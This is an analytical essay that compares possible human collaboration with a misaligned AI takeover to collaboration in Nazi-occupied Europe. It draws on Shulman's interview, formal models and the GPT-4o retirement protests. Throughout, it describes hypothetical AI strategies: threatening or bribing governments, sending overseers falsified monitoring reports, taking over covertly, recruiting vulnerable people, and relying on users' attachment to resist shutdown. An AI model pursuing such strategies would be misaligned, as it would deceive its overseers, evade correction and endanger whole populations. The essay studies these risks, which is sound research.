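
Carl Shulman, who studies the long-run effects of advanced AI, set out the argument about bargaining in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a June 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He supposes that many AI systems are misaligned and that people have lost control of the computers that run them. These AIs think and plan very well but have little physical power. People could still destroy the servers, and until the AIs had their own robots and factories, they would need some people to work for them and others to leave them alone.

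Suppose a government discovers this and considers destroying the servers, but the AIs can credibly threaten its population. Shulman thinks the government would then be facing something like a nuclear power rather than a criminal. The AIs could at first ask only to be left alone and promise to treat humanity well later, though nobody could check the promise. Patel objected that a government should see where this was leading and accept terrible losses rather than give up power for good. Shulman replied that its leaders would be comparing certain death now with a deal that might be tolerable or at least give them time to catch up. The AIs could also spare those who surrendered, or threaten leaders individually.

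Offers of help might work better than threats on countries that had fallen behind in AI. A misaligned AI could offer such a country the use of its abilities in return for buildings and workers. The country would see some of the benefits immediately, so it would not have to take everything on trust. An AI could also share designs and software and still have them, whereas Germany could offer Vichy little without giving something up.

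The AI could also warn each government that if it refused the deal, another might accept. Darlan made much the same argument to Vichy's ministers in 1941. The governments might all be better off refusing together, but each would have a reason to accept if it expected the others to accept.

Patel wondered what government would be stupid enough to help an AI build robot armies. Shulman said one might hope that none would, but he thought the AI would have plenty of arguments. It could say that it had never voted for the officials it was supposed to obey, or that keeping people alive and comfortable would take very little of its resources. When Patel brought up propaganda, Shulman said that people resist persuasion a good deal and that persuasion would be one of several tools the AI could use.

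This is all reasoning about incentives, and it assumes the AIs have already escaped control. Shulman does not say how likely any particular government would be to accept. But governments may respond differently to similar threats, as Denmark and Norway did in April 1940, and an AI making offers to many governments might need only one to give in, as Denmark's did.

### The conquistadors' allies

Shulman's main historical example is the Spanish conquest of Mexico. Hernán Cortés landed there in 1519 with a few hundred soldiers. When the Aztec capital fell two years later, most of the army besieging it came from local peoples who had their own reasons to hate the Aztecs. Shulman argues that the Spaniards' weapons let them win local battles, so groups that had not been able to combine before rallied around them. Spain then gradually subjugated its allies too. Patel adds that the British East India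 Company expanded similarly, by allying with one Indian kingdom against another.

Cortés's conquest of the Aztecs shows how a newcomer can exploit old quarrels. The Tlaxcalans, his most important allies, had been at war with the Aztecs for decades. They had to choose between a familiar enemy and a stranger whose strength they could only guess at. A government that feared its neighbour more than it feared an AI might make a similar choice. Kocher and colleagues' work on France fits this pattern, since many collaborators there cared more about defeating other French people than about Germany.

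The Spanish conquest of the Aztecs is weaker evidence about people who know that their ally means to rule them. The Tlaxcalans could hardly have foreseen three centuries of Spanish government. They also did better out of the alliance than Shulman's summary suggests, because Spain let them keep their local government and various privileges. Diplomacy and weapons do not explain the whole conquest, because a smallpox epidemic in 1520 also badly weakened the Aztecs.

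### A model of who refuses to unite

*Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) presents a mathematical model of the problem of divided opponents. In the model, a movement that wants to restrict AI that replaces human work opposes the companies and people who want to deploy it freely. Neither side has to be a misaligned AI, so applying the model to a dominant AI goes beyond what it was built for.

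The model treats the conflict as a series of battles. The movement divides its strength equally among *m* blocs. Its opponent is *s* times as strong and divides its strength among *n* blocs. In each battle, one bloc from each side fights, and each bloc's chance of winning is proportional to its strength. The movement wins the conflict if it gets *n* battles ahead and loses if it falls *m* battles behind.

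Suppose a movement faces an opponent that is five times as strong but divided into ten blocs. If the movement stays united, it is twice as strong as any single opposing bloc and has a two-in-three chance of winning each battle. It has only one bloc to lose, so defeat in the first battle would end the conflict, but its overall chance of winning is still 0.50. If it splits in two, each half is only as strong as an opposing bloc. Every battle is then even, and the movement has to get ten wins ahead before it falls two behind, so its overall chance drops to 0.17.

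Each member then decides whether to support unity. Uniting costs the member *c* once, and victory would bring a benefit *b* in every later period. The member discounts future benefits at a rate *r*, which makes victory worth *b*/(*e*ʳ − 1) in total. If uniting raises the chance of winning from *q*₀ to *q*₁, the member refuses when

(*b*/*c*) · (*q*₁ − *q*₀) / (*e*ʳ − 1) < 1.

The member refuses when the expected gain is smaller than the cost. Suppose someone thinks victory is worth ten times what uniting would cost, so that (*b*/*c*)/(*e*ʳ − 1) = 10. The table shows how that person's choice depends on how strong they believe the opponent is.

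| Believed strength *s* | Chance of winning as one bloc | Chance as two blocs | Expected gain from uniting, as a multiple of its cost | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 3.3 | Unite |
| 20 | 0.0005 | 0.0000009 | 0.005 | Refuse |

The person wants the same thing in both rows. But someone who believes the opponent is twenty times as strong would unite only if they valued victory about 2,050 times as much as what they would lose by uniting. If the opponent is actually five times as strong, that mistake could lead them to pass up an even chance of winning.

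Park and Tegmark call people who make this mistake defeatists. Their "collaborationists" expect to be better off if the other side wins, so for them *b* is negative and they refuse to unite even if it costs nothing. The category is broader than the historians' collaborationism, because it includes a careerist who expects a good job under the new order. Impatience can also stop people from uniting. The person in the table might expect a yearly benefit worth about half the cost and discount it at 5 per cent a year. Someone who discounted the same benefit at 50 per cent would value victory at less than the cost, and would refuse to unite even at *s* = 5.

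Defeatists and collaborationists should react differently to signs that the opponent is weakening. A defeatist may then join the resistance, as many French officials did after 1942, but a collaborationist wants the opponent to win and so has no such reason to change sides.

The model exaggerates how much damage one such person can do, because it lets any member veto unity. Norwegians did not need Quisling's agreement to resist him. Refusing to unite is also different from helping the enemy, so most of the people the model describes would only be waiting to see who won. Park and Tegmark give digital artists as an example. In 2022 some artists saw AI images as a serious threat to their work, while others thought the danger was overblown and waited. Within a year the images were good enough that many artists lost paid work to them. The evidence for what the artists were thinking is a handful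 of social media posts, but people in occupied France behaved in a similar way.

### Protecting other people, and staying alive

A minister who accepted Shulman's bargain could use Pétain's defence almost word for word, because the AI would have threatened to harm the population if he refused. Officials under him could say, in some cases correctly, that they were keeping the hospitals supplied and that a replacement would be worse.

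People already make a version of the replacement argument when they discuss who should build AI. Park and Tegmark quote Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who asked his listeners to imagine that everyone of good conscience refused to build it. Only people who ignored such scruples would then be left to build it. Park and Tegmark list this as an example of defeatism, but it is closer to the reasoning of the Dutch "mayor in wartime". Amodei was talking about developing AI, not serving one that had seized power, and he may well be right about who would be left. His remark shows only that people who work with AI readily make the argument.

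The wish to stay alive would be the most dependable motive. Soviet prisoners agreed to serve the German army that was starving them, and an AI that controlled the food supply could put people in a similar position. There is no present-day evidence of this, but the argument hardly depends on it. Help given to survive tends to be grudging, though. Some of the former prisoners deserted when they got the chance, so an AI would have to keep up the threat or keep watching its helpers.

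### Conviction and attachment

Some believers might share the AI's goals or think that a more intelligent being ought to rule. Others might care little about its goals but be attached to the AI itself as a friend or partner. Most of the committed collaborators in occupied Europe resembled the first group, although Darnand claimed that his men had acted out of loyalty to one person they admired.

A few prominent people have said they would welcome being succeeded by machines. Park and Tegmark quote Richard Sutton, a leading AI researcher, who said people should embrace the succession and prepare for it. They also quote an account of an argument in which Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, asked why it would matter if machines surpassed humans, since that would just be the next stage of evolution. Someone who holds such a view has less reason to object if an AI seizes power, though neither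 man was offering to help a particular AI do so.

There is much more evidence of attachment, and the best-documented case is GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) said it did so because some subscribers needed more time to adapt their work and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026.

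In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the GPT-4o protest. About 27 per cent expressed personal attachment to the model, and 13 per cent described depending on it for work. One user wrote that their companion, Rui, was no longer Rui without GPT-4o. Others wrote as though in mourning. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people writing for an audience may exaggerate their grief.

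The campaign lasted much longer than that. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts written by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the roughly 23,000 posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37 per cent mentioned trust or an emotional bond, and 29 per cent mentioned users' rights. Only about 2 per cent of all classifiable posts were mainly about switching to something else. Wu classified the posts with GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the model in dispute, so the percentages may not be exact.

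Part of the protest was ordinary anger at a company. Lai found that about 15 per cent of posts used the language of rights, but the share rose to 52 per cent among the posts that described the change as forced on users, of which there were only 31. The #keep4o campaigners also complained of broken promises and too little notice in their *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), although they condemned the "unethical liquidation of a sophisticated cognitive asset" as well.

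The case is relevant to misaligned AI partly because people at OpenAI saw problems with the model. According to Wu, the company withdrew an update in April 2025 that had made GPT-4o too flattering. That November, a member of its technical staff who posts as "roon" called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would die soon. The users who defended it either disagreed or did not mind. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes their attachment a safety concern. This can happen without any planning by the model. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users went beyond protest and began building their own versions.

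The campaign to keep GPT-4o shows that some people will oppose switching off an AI because they are fond of it. But GPT-4o was not trying to take power, and its defenders were asking for access to a product, so the campaign does not show that they would keep defending an AI that was hurting other people. There is also little sign of a mass movement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), only 0.1 per cent of users were still choosing the model on a given day, though that figure probably understates the attachment because people who did not pay could not choose it. The campaigners won in August 2025 but lost in February 2026, so OpenAI could evidently override them once it was willing to accept the complaints.

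### Backing the expected winner

If an AI looked certain to win, some people who would otherwise have opposed it might help it. Some already speak of AI's dominance as settled, including Sutton, who has called the succession to AI "inevitable". Park and Tegmark point out that such remarks would encourage defeatism in anyone who believed them, but that this does not prove the speakers intended it.

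People in occupied Europe could check German claims against foreign radio broadcasts or their neighbours' news from the front. An AI's progress might be harder to judge. In Shulman's scenario, AIs that control the monitoring software send their overseers reassuring reports while they prepare to take over. An AI with that much influence over information could also make itself look stronger than it was. In Park and Tegmark's model, this would raise the believed value of *s* without having to raise the real one. But looking too strong too early could unite people who had been quarrelling, so an AI might prefer people to feel safe until it was ready.

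### Carrying on with the job

For most officials under the occupation, helping Germany meant going to work as usual. Something similar could happen with AI even if no AI is trying to take over. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well mainly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending equals around 70 per cent of GDP. If AI did most of the work, firms and states would have less reason to do what people wanted.

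Competition would drive the change. A company that insisted on close human supervision would be slower than a rival that let AI make the decisions, and might eventually go out of business. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies' profits would have less need to keep its citizens content. People might try to use the state to protect their economic position, but the companies replacing them would increasingly influence the state. Kulveit and colleagues think humans could permanently lose control this way, even if no AI planned it.

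The managers in this account are a little like the Belgian steelmakers, since each can truthfully say that refusing alone would only move the business elsewhere. They are also like the Dutch employees who filled in the declaration of descent, because no single step looks important enough to resign over. But the managers have no occupier to collaborate with, and one who lets an AI choose the company's suppliers is not siding with a misaligned AI.

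Gradual disempowerment matters here mainly as preparation for a takeover. The countries Germany conquered already had working ministries and population registers, so Germany had only to give their officials new orders. If a misaligned AI took control of systems that already directed what people bought, whom they hired or which cases they investigated, its orders would reach people who were used to following those systems. Many would probably carry on for a while before noticing the change. Once they knew, they would be in a position more like that of the officials of 1940, with the same reasons to put off a decision.

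### Working for pay

People have already begun working for AI systems. RentAHuman, a website that Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched on 1 February 2026, lets AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, hire people for physical work. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* describes an offer of $100 for going to a crowded place and holding up a sign saying that an AI had paid for it. Other jobs have included checking that a shop exists and watering a tree. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports that, by the platform's own count, more than 776,000 people had signed up.

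The one published trial, Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), suggests that far fewer have earned much. Its reporter worked there for two days and earned nothing. Signing up is free, and many people, including the JURIST writer, did it out of curiosity.

It is often unclear whether a person or a program is the real employer. According to JURIST, an agent usually works for a company or developer. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 981 listings from one day in May 2026, nearly all of them from RentAHuman. Three-quarters of the listings from accounts the site labelled as agents or bots involved acting in the physical world, proving one's location or repeated monitoring, compared with 55 per cent of those from accounts labelled as human. The accounts labelled as software therefore asked more often for things that software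 cannot do, though the sample was not random and the labels may not be reliable.

These workers show that plenty of people do not mind having an AI boss when the job is harmless. They do not show that people would do harmful work, but an AI might hide the harm from them. The JURIST piece warns that an agent could divide a criminal job into innocent-looking errands, so that no worker would know their purpose. Such workers would help a misaligned AI without siding with it. Henneicke's bounty hunters are a closer comparison for people who would side with an AI, because they knew whom they were helping. An AI with stolen or earned funds could presumably find some people like them, just as human criminals do.

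### How few helpers would be enough

None of these motives has to be common for the argument to work. Shulman notes that the more an AI could strengthen its human allies, the fewer of them it would need. If it gave one faction much better intelligence and weapons, that faction could soon become too dangerous for anyone to attack. The Nazi parties of north-west Europe were small but still useful to Germany. Even if only one adult in a thousand were willing to help an AI, a country with 50 million adults would have 50,000 willing helpers.

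Most of those 50,000 would have nothing useful to offer. An AI would need people with access to a data centre, a ministry or a police force, for example, and these people are rare and often under some supervision. It might be unusually good at finding them, though. Germany had to recruit through offices, newspapers and posters, whereas an AI that already talked privately with millions of people would be able to identify those who were lonely or in debt. But each approach would be risky, because one person who reported it could expose the AI while people could still switch it off.

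## The case that the comparison fails

A dominant AI's position would differ in several ways from Germany's after 1940, but the argument that it would find human helpers assumes the two would be roughly the same. Some of the differences would make people less willing to help an AI, some would make them more willing, and a few would mean that their willingness hardly mattered.

### How long an AI would need people

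Germany needed more foreign workers and officials as the war went on, but an AI might need fewer human helpers over time. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposes watching for the point at which a population of AI systems could survive and grow without any people, which she thinks is plausibly five to ten years away. The systems would have to run the mines, power stations and chip factories, and repair the robots that worked in them. Once they could do that, human helpers would have little to offer.

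In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about when AI will be able to do without people. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluator METR, thinks it will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee, a journalist, gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years. He has reported on self-driving cars and delivery robots, which worked well for years without becoming common, and he thinks humanoid robots still have clumsy hands and wear out too quickly. He also points to knowledge that nobody has written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra answers that companies stand to profit from training AI on this knowledge, and that a capable enough system could work out the rest by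 trial and error.

Cotra and Lee also discuss a halfway stage, in which people wearing cameras and earpieces do physical work under an AI's direction. Cotra suggests that thousands of people might be enough. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions, because people would have to be on site when machines fail, such as when a robot gets stuck at a mine in Chile. He hopes that people would not put up with this. The history of occupied Europe gives some reason to doubt that, at least if the AI controlled the food.

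Robots also take time to build. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and that the supply of precision gears currently limits output to about 500,000 a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think output could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Replacing 30 million workers with one robot each would take an AI ten years at 3 million robots a year, or three years at 10 million. But Denain and Rivière assume that humans manage the factories, and they mostly leave out robots that build other robots, so an AI in charge of production might be much faster.

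Even three years is not much shorter than the occupation of France, so an AI that took power early would need people for long enough to make recruiting them worthwhile. But it might be able to choose when to act. In the scenario Shulman described to Patel, AIs that had secretly taken over their own servers could let people go on building robots for them, and would need far fewer helpers by the time they showed themselves. A short period of dependence would not reduce fear as a motive; it would mainly weaken habit and profit, because both require a lasting job or customer.

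### When dependence protects people

An AI might have a reason to treat people well while it still depended on them. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, built a mathematical model to find out when this would happen. They ask which kinds of behaviour would spread if AI systems that copied themselves more successfully became more common. They don't assume that these systems plan or bargain.

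In the model, many copies of an AI share the same design. Each copy either does something useful for people, which costs it a fraction *c* of its resources, or spends everything on making more copies. Occasionally, with probability *p*, a failure hits all the copies at once, and they need restoring. People restore some of them and try to favour the useful ones. Their accuracy *s* runs from 0.5, which is no better than chance, to 1, which is perfect. The AI can also restore itself, and *h* is its capacity to do so divided by people's capacity. If people offer no other reward, natural selection favours a population in which the share of useful behaviour is

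*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/(2*s* − 1) − (1 − *p*)*h*/(2*s* − 1),

or zero if the result is negative. The first term is the value of being useful as insurance against a failure. The second subtracts the help that reaches useless copies by mistake, and the third subtracts what the AI can do for itself. The table uses one of Lo and Zhao's examples, in which failures happen 2 per cent of the time and being useful costs 10 per cent of a copy's resources.

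| Accuracy of human help | AI cannot restore itself | Self-repair at 10% of human capacity | Self-repair at 20% of human capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 15% | 4% | 0 |
| 90% | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| 85% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Useful behaviour disappears long before the AI can do without people, and it disappears even when the AI depends on them completely if they are careless about which systems they help. Where some useful behaviour survives, there may be too little of it to keep the human population from shrinking. In one set of 1,000 simulations with the same starting conditions, only 52 per cent produced a useful enough AI in time for people to go on flourishing. However, if the AI cannot restore itself at all, it cannot drive the human population to zero, because its own numbers collapse as people become fewer.

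The percentages depend on invented inputs, and a real AI might threaten the people who refused to repair it. But the result about careless help fits the history fairly well. Denmark's cooperation protected its Jews for three years partly because Germany stood to lose that cooperation. Vichy kept making offers even though Germany had mostly ignored them, so Germany had little reason to treat France better. Lo and Zhao also find that people may stop checking, since checking takes effort and everyone shares the benefit. Someone who kept an AI running whatever it did to other people would save himself that effort but leave them worse off.

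### What people could bargain with

Vichy had a fleet, an empire and a police force that Germany wanted, but it got little in return for them. In November 1942 the French navy sank its own ships at Toulon to keep them out of German hands. Most people, and many governments, would have even less to offer an advanced AI.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, calculates the largest share of the available resources that an AI with no concern for people would give up for their cooperation. If it can produce a fraction *θ* of its full output without them, that share is 1 − *θ*. Suppose AI lets people get ten times as much from the same resources. They could then live as well as they did before AI with a tenth of the resources, so a deal that left them no worse off would be possible until the AI could produce 90 per cent of its output alone. Beyond that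 point, people would need some way to do the AI serious damage to get such a deal. Mohseni mentions the horses and mules of the United States, most of which disappeared once tractors and motor vehicles could do their work.

People might not get such a deal even while it was possible. An AI that bargained well would offer them only enough to keep them working. They could accept that peacefully and still be worse off than before AI existed. If several similar groups could supply the same thing, none would get more than it would have had without an agreement. German officials similarly used competition when they supported Doriot and Déat as alternatives to Vichy.

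A country that controlled something an AI could not get elsewhere would be in a much better position to bargain. Cotra points out in her discussion with Lee that the Taiwanese company TSMC is the bottleneck in making AI chips. But in one of Mohseni's calculations, the small group that controls such a bottleneck stays better off until the AI is nearly independent, while everyone else needs the AI to care about them much earlier. Weak bargaining power therefore undermines the claim to be protecting a nation, but the few people with the most to bargain with could still hope for personal gain without asking for anything on behalf of others.

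### Whether anyone could believe its promises

People in 1940 could judge Germany by its laws and its record. Hitler had signed the Munich agreement in September 1938 and broken it the following March. An AI might have no comparable record, and even the company that built it might not know its goals. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that this would make it hard for people and AI to agree on peace terms. A fast-growing power also has trouble making believable promises, because it will soon be able to demand better terms. The two sides might also find few limits on fighting that both could observe, since an AI may have no cities or civilians. Germany, by contrast, probably treated British and American prisoners better than Soviet ones partly because Britain and the United States held so many Germans.

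*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that an AI need not have the sense of honour that sometimes leads people to keep promises. That sense probably evolved because our ancestors had to deal with one another repeatedly, and an AI has a very different origin. Once an AI was powerful enough, it would also have no practical reason to keep its word, because nobody could punish it. Even a sincere AI could not prove its sincerity. Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, MIRI, has designed simple programs that read each other's code and cooperate only if each can prove that the other will, but people cannot read an AI's intentions in that way.

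The same essay gives the example of Mir Jafar, a commander in Bengal who became its ruler in 1757 with the East India Company's help. The Company removed him three years later and was soon governing Bengal itself. But the essay also grants that many rulers have rewarded foreign supporters generously.

The best reply is that an AI controlling an economy far larger than today's might need only a tiny share of it to give its helpers the comfortable life it had promised. Mohseni agrees that growth would make people easy to satisfy, but points out that this doesn't give an indifferent AI any reason to satisfy them. It would have a reason while it still needed other helpers, who would be watching how it treated the first ones. So its promises would be least believable once it no longer needed help, which is when most of the promised rewards would be due.

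Helpers could avoid much of this problem by asking for immediate payment. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* makes a similar point about deals between AI developers and AIs they suspect of hidden goals. The developers cannot rely on an AI's promise to behave well later, but they can buy something they can check quickly, such as evidence of past sabotage. Similarly, someone who wants money or medicine today needs to trust the AI much less than a minister who wants his country to survive.

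This difference weakens the hopes of protecting a nation and of gaining a good place in the new order far more than it weakens greed or fear. Even those hopes might not weaken much. Germany's broken promises were public knowledge in 1940, yet many experienced politicians still thought they could work with Hitler.

### A takeover with no liberation

Many collaborators feared that the Allies would come back and punish them. If an AI's victory were permanent, its helpers would not have to fear being punished after a liberation.

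Whether a victory would last could determine whether a man helps the likely winner. Suppose he expects punishment for backing the loser to be four times as bad as the reward for backing the winner is good. He should help only if he is at least 80 per cent sure of a lasting victory. If he thinks any victory has a one-in-four chance of being undone, he can never be more than 75 per cent sure, so he should never help. If he thinks an AI's victory would be permanent, 80 per cent confidence that the AI will win is enough.

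A permanent victory would also remove the chance to change sides. The Paris police arrested Jews in 1942 and fought the Germans in August 1944, but Shulman told Patel that no such late revolt would succeed against an AI that had won. There are already enough phones and cameras to watch everyone, and an AI could go through the recordings without tiring. People who had helped it reluctantly, planning to turn against it later, would no longer be able to.

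The difference matters less before the outcome is clear. An AI's first helpers would still face human courts if it failed, probably without an occupying army to protect them. In 2023 Shulman put the chance of a forcible AI takeover at about one in four or one in five. Someone who accepted that estimate would be foolish to join early for the reward. But if an AI began to look unbeatable, permanence would make siding with it more attractive than siding with Germany ever was. It would also strengthen Darlan's argument for helping early, because there might be nothing left to offer later.

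### Belonging

Fascism offered some Europeans a place in its hierarchy. A Dutch or Norwegian volunteer could tell himself that he belonged to the same Germanic people as the men training him. An AI shares no nation, ancestry or species with any human, so it could not plausibly tell recruits that they were its own people.

This makes one kind of conviction less likely, but collaborators had other kinds. Germany ranked Ukrainians far below Germans, yet Ukrainian nationalists helped it because they wanted a state and hated the Soviet Union. Many French collaborators cared more about defeating the French left than about joining a German race. An AI could offer to help one human group against another without pretending to belong to either. The users who campaigned to keep GPT-4o also became attached to a program they knew was not human.

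A human movement that supported an AI could provide much of the companionship people would not get from the AI itself. Some members of the Dutch NSB valued the party for its social life, and an AI's supporters could also have meetings, friends and common enemies. The lack of a shared identity with the AI is therefore a good reason to expect fewer ideological volunteers of the SS type, but a much weaker reason to expect few helpers, since the SS volunteers were a tiny part of the help Germany received.

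### A takeover nobody notices

Norwegians knew they were under occupation when German troops marched into Oslo, but an AI might take control without telling anyone. Shulman told Patel that people might find out only when an automated army stopped obeying orders. In the slower process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, rising incomes could hide the change, since people might get richer while a growing share of the economy served purposes that had nothing to do with them.

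Software has already deceived the people responsible for a dangerous site. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay that collects historical analogies for the risks of advanced AI, describes how the Stuxnet worm damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges while sending false readings to the monitoring systems, so that the breakdowns looked like ordinary wear. The operators unknowingly helped the saboteurs by keeping the machines running, but nobody would say they had taken the saboteurs' side.

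People who helped a hidden AI would not have decided to side with it, so none of the six motives would apply to them. If most takeovers were likely to be hidden, we could learn rather little about them from the history of collaboration.

But the secret might not hold. Lo and Zhao mention a 2026 test at OpenAI in which about 700 AI agents helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outsiders learned about it. An engineer who found something similar during a real takeover would have to decide whether to report it, and might keep quiet because he was afraid, owned shares in the company or thought it was somebody else's job. His position would be close to that of a Dutch official in the autumn of 1940, except that far fewer people would face the choice. Secrecy would make habit more useful to an AI, because people who didn't know about the takeover would have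 no reason to stop working. The other motives would apply only to the few who found out.

### The choice of the Nazi case

People usually choose a historical analogy with an outcome in mind. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* does this openly. It pairs thirteen possible dangers of superintelligent AI with past cases that it presents as examples of a similar pattern doing serious harm. Such a list can show that a danger is possible but not how common it is, because it leaves out the cases that ended well.

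Helpers fared differently in other conquests. One of the essay's examples is the Manchu conquest of China. In 1644 the Ming general Wu Sangui let the Manchus through the Great Wall so that they could help him fight rebels. He could not undo that decision, but the new dynasty made him a prince, and he governed a large territory in the south-west for years before he rebelled in 1673. His reward was far better than Quisling's. Someone who considered only his case might conclude that helping a stronger newcomer brings a fairly good reward, at least for a general with an army.

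The comparison can also lead people to assume, without argument, that siding with a dominant AI would be wrong, because almost everyone now regards Nazi Germany as evil. After 1945 many Germans and Japanese worked for Allied occupiers, often for the same mix of reasons as people who had collaborated with the Nazis. They wanted to protect their countries, feed their families and keep their jobs. In 1949 the opposition leader Kurt Schumacher mocked Konrad Adenauer, West Germany's first chancellor, as the "chancellor of the Allies". Few historians would call Adenauer a collaborator today, mostly because the Allies used their power differently from the Nazis.

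A misaligned AI need not resemble the Nazis, since it might want some resources and otherwise leave people alone. Mohseni cites Matthew Barnett's argument that an AI that no longer needed people would also have less reason to harm them, and agrees that this could hold if the AI's goals were limited and people cared only about what they consumed. Helping such an AI would still be a serious betrayal if it took power by force, but it would be different from helping to deport people to Auschwitz.

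The Nazi case is still unusually good evidence about how people respond to threats, bribes and a probable winner, because few conquerors have ruled so many countries at once, under such different arrangements, and left so many records of the people who helped them. But Hitler's intentions are not evidence of what an AI would want.

### Who would be called a collaborator

The comparison also gives people a way to insult others as collaborators. Someone who uses a chatbot, works for an AI company, opposes a particular regulation or thinks that AI systems might deserve rights is not siding with a misaligned AI. Shulman, who explained at length to Patel how to recognise an AI takeover, also said in that conversation that people should give AIs moral consideration as time goes on, and that a fair society of humans and AIs would be a good future to aim for.

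The word "collaborationist" is already spreading beyond its historical meaning. As Park and Tegmark use it, it would include an artist who likes AI images. Such a broad definition may be harmless in an equation, but in a political argument it would group the artist with the Milice.

After the liberation of France, crowds punished women for sleeping with Germans, while many of the officials who had organised deportations kept their careers. People tend to accuse whoever is visible and easy to reach. With AI, those people might well be lonely users and junior employees. A false accusation could also make a real takeover harder to stop. After Pucheu's execution, the men at Vichy could expect to be treated as traitors whatever they did. An engineer who expected the same would have less reason to report what he had seen.
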